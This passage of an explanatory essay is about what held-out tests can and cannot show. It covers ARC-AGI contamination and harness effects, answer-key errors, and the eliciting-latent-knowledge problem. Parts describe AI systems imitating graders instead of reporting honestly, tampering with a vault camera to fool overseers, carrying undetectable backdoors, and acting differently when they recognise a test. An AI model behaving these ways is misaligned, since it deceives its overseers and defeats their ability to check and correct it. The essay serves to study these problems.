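Chollet and colleagues' evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. The model had evidently learned from ARC material. The researchers say they can't measure how much this knowledge raised its score or tell whether the training was deliberate.

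GPT-5.2's lower scores when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols are consistent with knowledge overfitting but don't prove it.

Such a score can accurately estimate how often the model would solve more puzzles from the same designers, but it is too high as a measure of how well the model works out unfamiliar kinds of rule. In the list example, a learner that has practised on thousands of the teacher's rules might guess "largest number" because this teacher often uses that rule.

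*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 by February 2026. The gap between this and the competition winner's 24% does not measure knowledge overfitting, because the competition limited computing power and its winner had trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. The winner spent about $0.20 per task, compared with $13.62 for Gemini.

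Vahdati and colleagues say that high scores alone can't distinguish better reasoning from contamination or tuning to the benchmark, so they look at whether ability carries over to the benchmark's next version. Scores fell from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, and again on an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, where the best system scored 12.58%. But each version was also designed to be harder. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore each game to discover its rules and goal.

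Earlier scores on ARC-AGI-3 were low, but on 3 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's semi-private games in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize considers this real progress towards generalisation, but not proof of general intelligence. The result weakens any claim that current models can succeed only on the older puzzle format. However, ARC-AGI-3 also has a public set, so the result does not show how much practice on similar games contributed.

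### The same games with a different harness

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the *harness*, the program that passes a game to the model, returns its moves and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The next table shows ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort.

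| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with no reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company turned on the same two features.

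A comparison between models therefore needs the same harness for both. TNW notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that a newer model had become the first to reach 100%. That figure can't be compared with either of Astra's unless we know which harness was used.

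Tuning a harness can also be a form of adaptive reuse. A developer who tries many settings on the same hidden games and reports the best result has used those games to choose the settings. Astra's 99.9% is the highest of several runs, but the others in that harness were all at least 96.7%, so picking the best one made little difference. In the Standard harness, by contrast, changing the reasoning effort alone could shift the score by 45 points.

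### Drawing fresh items for every test

The simplest way to keep repeated use from making a held-out set less reliable is to use each item only once. Dwork and colleagues note that collecting a new held-out set for each step was previously the only approach known to be safe. If the new items are independent of all earlier feedback, the factor of 2ᴮ disappears and the bound for a fixed rule applies again. The new items themselves also can't have leaked, though a model may have trained on similar ones.

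Writing new items by hand takes a lot of work. People create every ARC task, and for ARC-AGI-2 the organisers then tested candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public. A program can generate items with much less work, provided that it also computes the right answers. For the list rule, a short script could produce a thousand new lists and the largest number in each in well under a second.

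Scores from different batches are harder to compare, because one batch may be easier than another. The tester can avoid this by running both the old and the new model on each new batch, which also allows the paired comparison that Blum and Hardt used. But this requires retesting the old model each time, and a company may have withdrawn it by then.

The lists a generator produces also have patterns in common, and a wrong rule can give the right answer whenever those patterns hold. Suppose the teacher's script draws up to five numbers from 0 to 9 and shuffles them. "Last number" soon fails on the shuffled lists. But "the largest number below ten" and "the largest of the first five numbers" fit the three visible examples and every list the script can produce. More lists from this script would not expose either rule, just as more ascending lists would not expose "last number". The first rule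 gives 9 for [3, 12, 9], where the right answer is 12.

The bound still holds in this case, because it concerns accuracy on the generator's own lists, and the wrong rule gets all of them right. Repeated scores can guide a developer towards such a rule because they show what kind of items the generator produces, though they no longer reveal anything about the particular items in the next batch. If the generator is public, the developer can also train on unlimited output from it.

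Human-written items can have the same weakness. Vahdati and colleagues report that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks needed only one or two steps of reasoning, that some kinds of transformation were common, and that a program could solve many tasks by trying large numbers of combinations. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers removed every evaluation task that entrants had solved in the original 2020 competition and designed new tasks that require several interacting rules.

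A tester who relies on a generator can look for its regularities the same way they look for rival rules. One method is to collect wrong rules that pass a large batch of generated items, then change the generator until it produces items that refute them. For the list rule, it would need to produce longer lists, negative numbers and numbers above nine. Batzoglou's generator for logic problems used a similar check.

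The tester can also keep a second generator secret and use it only for the final test. Ideally, somebody else writes it without seeing the first. A rule that depends on patterns in the first generator's output is then more likely to fail, unless both authors made the same assumptions. Two people who think of a list as a few small whole numbers could each write a generator that never produces [3, 12, 9].

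## What held-out tests cannot settle

A tester can have two people write separate generators, keep both secret and use every item only once. Even then, a learner can get every item right with a wrong rule or lose marks despite having the right one.

### A rule that passes any finite test

However many lists the teacher puts in a test for "largest number", some lists will be missing from both the test and the visible examples. Suppose [9, 2, 6] is one of them. The rule "return the largest number, but for [9, 2, 6] return 6" fits the visible examples and passes the whole test, but it returns the wrong number if [9, 2, 6] comes next.

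The teacher can refute that rule by adding [9, 2, 6] to the test. But another wrong rule can then be built the same way from a list that is still missing, because the test is finite and there are infinitely many lists. However many rules a test refutes, some wrong rules will always pass along with the intended one.

The argument fails if a tester can check every possible input. A computer that checks a million lists a second could check all 111,110 lists of one to five numbers from 0 to 9 in about a tenth of a second. It would take about three hours to check lists of up to ten numbers, and about 3.5 million years to check lists of up to 20.

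In practice, testers try to exclude only plausible rivals, which is reasonable, and a rule with an arbitrary exception for one list is not plausible. But that judgement comes from a preference among rules that testers bring to the test, like those based on entrenchment or description length, and not from the test itself.

A tester may also misjudge which wrong rules a learner is likely to adopt. Some of Warstadt and Bowman's classifiers, for example, followed a pattern that nobody had predicted. The wrong rules that similar learners have adopted are a better guide to what to test for than intuition.

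When the learner's rule is a program, someone can also read it. In the teacher's program, after the first number is read, the best number so far is the largest one read. Each later step keeps this true, so at the end it is the largest in the whole list. This proof covers lists of every length, and an exception for [9, 2, 6] would show up as extra code.

Nobody can yet read a large neural network in this way. A network's own statement of its rule is weaker evidence, because the network may use a different rule. Searching for inputs on which two models differ doesn't always help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that two models can differ on inputs that no efficient search of their answers could find.

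### Answer keys that contain the graders' mistakes

A wrong rule can also pass because the answer key is wrong. Chauhan and colleagues saw this when a misled model's code computed the key, and people can make similar errors. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in each of 100 lists, and the assistant writing the key reads only the first three numbers of each. In five lists, the largest number comes later. For [4, 7, 2, 9], the assistant writes 7. A truthful learner answers 9 and is marked wrong, while a learner that imitates the assistant answers 7 and is marked right.

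| Answer key | Truthful learner | Learner that imitates the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's key for all 100 lists | 95% | 100% |
| The assistant's key without the five lists | 100% | 100% |
| A corrected key for all 100 lists | 100% | 95% |

If the tester removes the items that the assistant got wrong, a model that imitates the assistant will score the same as one that learned the right rule. To tell them apart, the tester needs the right answers to the removed items.

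In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes the same problem for systems that answer questions about the world. A developer trains a system on people's answers to questions they can answer reliably. The developer hopes the system will learn to answer honestly from everything it knows, which Christiano calls the *intended policy*. The system might instead learn to predict what people would answer. This is one form of what he calls the *instrumental policy*, which answers well only because doing so earns a good training score.

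The two policies give different answers only where people are mistaken or deceived. In those cases only the intended policy gives the truth, but its answer is scored as wrong if those same people wrote the answer key.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation unrelated to the ARC puzzles. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. A second part, the *reporter*, can use the information behind the prediction to answer questions. People write its training answers after watching the video. Training could produce either of two reporters:

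- A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in two situations that look the same on camera:

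| What happened | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone, but the camera hides this | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the people who label the videos make any mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the training data better. If they make none, the two reporters fit equally well, and which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive bias.

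There are arguments for either outcome. Honest answers might be simpler to learn, because the system already has the facts and only needs to translate them. But a system whose main task involves predicting people already has what it needs to imitate them, so translation might be harder for it to learn. As with "last number" and "largest number", which rule is shorter depends on the concepts the learner already has.

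In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this problem. One of their examples is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not whether the sun was shining, so the developers can't check answers about sunshine directly.

An honest system and one that gives whatever answer the graders would accept can both earn the best possible score, even after conditions change. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback and behaviour is certain to produce the honest one, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that honesty is unlikely, and it does not apply to methods that use evidence from inside the system.

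### Better graders and known errors

In *A problem and three ideas*, Christiano suggests a more direct check that uses two ways of labelling data, one simple and one more careful. The developer trains the learner on simple labels that are known to be right, then tests it on harder questions where the two ways disagree. In the list example, a second assistant would read every list to the end. The developer would train the learner on lists where the two assistants agree and test it on lists where they disagree, such as [4, 7, 2, 9]. A learner that imitates the first assistant would fail the test.

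The method can't detect mistakes that both ways of labelling share. If the system fails the check, the developer starts again with a new system, and every restart reuses the same test questions.

A capable learner may also correct some of its graders' errors without help. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, discuss earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. They suggest that systematic errors that follow a simple pattern are the most likely to survive. A learner would find it hard to copy occasional random slips by the assistant, but easy to learn a rule like "the largest of the first three numbers".

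Harris and colleagues tried telling the learner how reliable its grader was. In one experiment, a small language model saw a simple addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. It earned one point for rejecting a wrong answer, but between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it. Each prompt included a label giving the grader's suggestibility. For the test, the researchers set this label to zero, a value that had not occurred in training.

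Average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for training without labels. Results varied widely, and in three of the nine runs the model kept accepting wrong answers. The training was also only partly misleading, because rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward whenever the label indicated less than one point for accepting it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels that named the slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An automatic grader rated 64.8% of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. The method also requires the developer to know how the graders err, and a developer who knows that can sometimes correct the key instead.

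### Telling apart two causes of the same result

If a system's answers don't show whether a report is true or only convincing, the way the system produced them might. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asks whether it is always possible to tell different ways of producing the same answer apart in a reasonable amount of computing time. In the vault example, the camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because someone has tampered with the camera. The post's closest analogy is to tests for prime numbers.

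The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and dividing aⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 fails. Every prime passes, and nearly all numbers that pass are prime. But a few composite numbers, called *Carmichael numbers*, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

A prime passes because it has no smaller factors apart from 1. The number 561 is not prime, but it passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors (3, 11 and 17) gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

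Suppose a learner saw many random numbers that passed the Fermat test and took passing to mean "prime". It would do well on a random held-out set, because Carmichael numbers are rare. But if someone used the learner's rule to search for a prime with some further property that few primes have, the search might return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a system that searches for actions after which the camera shows a diamond might settle on tampering if that is easier than protecting the diamond.

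In this case, a better test, Rabin–Miller, can separate the two causes by looking at smaller powers of *a*. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave 1, so 561 is not prime.

The Alignment Research Center hoped to prove that any two sufficiently different mechanisms can be told apart efficiently, and that tampering always counts as a different mechanism. The post's author knew of no clear counterexample, but gave only "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. The claim is very strong because it would have to hold for every kind of computation. Even if a better test exists, a learner may not find it, just as mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a fast and reliable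 test for primes.

If the claim is false, no reward for honesty could teach a system to report tampering, because it would have no efficient way to recognise it. People who examined the system's internal processing would face the same obstacle. The post considers three alternatives:

- make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier
- make them hard enough that fooling them takes a deliberate plan, and look for signs of the plan
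- check that the system understands its situation well enough to know when its sensors are wrong

Independent sensors are the most practical of these measures today, but a system whose plans nobody can follow might fool them all. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that nobody has yet turned the idea of detecting when a result is good "for the wrong reasons" into a precise mathematical claim. The author can't explain how such a detector would work and doubts that any colleague can, although many remain optimistic.

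### When several answers are defensible

An answer key can be wrong in a milder way if it lists only one of several reasonable answers. For [3, −8, 5], the largest number is usually 5, but someone who measures size by distance from zero could answer −8. The three visible examples contain only positive numbers, so they fit both meanings. If the key accepts only 5, the item tests whether the learner shares the teacher's convention.

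Plain questions can have the same problem. Christiano describes a system that reports "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did enter and then altered the surveillance records. A reader commented on *A problem and three ideas* that the same report might be fair if the question was about security and the only visitor was an authorised employee.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had a student check samples from seven of their datasets. The student agreed with the answer keys 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% on a dataset that asked which of two internet forum comments had received more upvotes. The votes provide an exact key, but a careful reader may have good reasons to prefer the less popular comment. The task may also just be difficult, and we can't tell from the agreement rate how much each explanation contributed.

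ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts partly because some of its puzzles may be ambiguous. As Land explains, the organisers gave people two attempts as well, so human and machine results are comparable in this respect. But a second attempt can hide the failure that a diagnostic item is meant to expose. A learner that can't decide between "last number" and "largest number" could answer 6 and 9 for [9, 2, 6] and get full marks.

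A tester can reduce this problem by giving several items for each rule and asking the learner to choose two rules rather than two answers to each item. Either convention for negative numbers could then pass if the learner applied it throughout. The tester can also ask several people to answer the test items from the visible examples. If they split between two answers, the tester can accept both or add an example that rules one out. Agreement makes the answer key fairer, although people may share an assumption that the examples do not support.

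### Cases that nobody can stage in advance

Held-out tests leave out some cases because nobody can create the situation or find out the right answer in time. Clymer and colleagues note that people can judge a response to "provide a grocery list for a healthy meal" but may not be able to judge a response to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research".

Rare failures cause a similar difficulty. By the earlier 3/n rule, a tester needs about three million answers from the same source, all correct, to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses. At one minute per answer, grading them would take a person 50,000 hours.

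Sometimes a new instrument supplies the missing answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle used a telescope to find it about one degree from where they had predicted. Until then, nobody could check the calculation by looking at the planet.

When the correct answer won't be known in time, a tester can look for similar cases with known answers. Clymer and colleagues compare this to testing aircraft parts in wind tunnels. They studied *reward models*, which are used to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and created 69 pairs of datasets in which the test set differs from the training set in some important way. For example, a model might be trained on easy puzzles and tested on harder ones.

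A reward model built on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming instructions chose the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time. That score does not establish a general grasp of instructions, because models often failed items that the researchers wrote to separate rival rules. In one item, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn the model $100. Models tended to prefer responses that resembled ordinary internet text, and on most questions those responses also follow the instruction.

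The researchers collected the 15 most difficult pairs into a benchmark. Even the methods that did best overall scored near or below chance on six of them. The models tested date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The history result still shows that a large change of subject may not separate two rules. Even with good substitute cases, the tester has to judge whether they resemble the real case in the ways that matter.

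A tester also can't fully reproduce ordinary use, with no test under way, and a system may act differently when it recognises a test. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now the Alignment Research Center's executive director, writes that AI systems "are already fully aware that they are being evaluated". If a system does act differently, its test score may be a poor guide to how it will act in use, and a tester would need other evidence, such as records of its everyday work or internal processing.

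The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate how often a model would fail from its internal workings, without having to observe a failure. It aims to do this without ever assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what the tester has seen. One of its examples is the question of whether numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd, and the task is to estimate the average score.

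Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers have an even count and 40 an odd one. The usual estimate is the sample average, (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. The alternative assumes that even and odd counts are equally common and that one number's count gives no information about another's. Under these assumptions, the sample adds only its own total of 20 to a sum over about a billion numbers, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. This kind of estimate therefore depends on a good account of how the numbers, or the parts of a model, behave.

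For one simple kind of neural network, the researchers have a method that estimates the average output from the weights more efficiently than sampling does. Its accuracy is an average over many possible settings of the weights. Trained networks are harder because the estimate must account for the structure that training creates. The researchers don't yet fully understand how to do this in even one non-trivial example.

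Christiano gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass human researchers. Even if it succeeds, a tester will need samples of the inputs people actually send, because a model's weights can't show how often users will ask for homework help or relationship advice.
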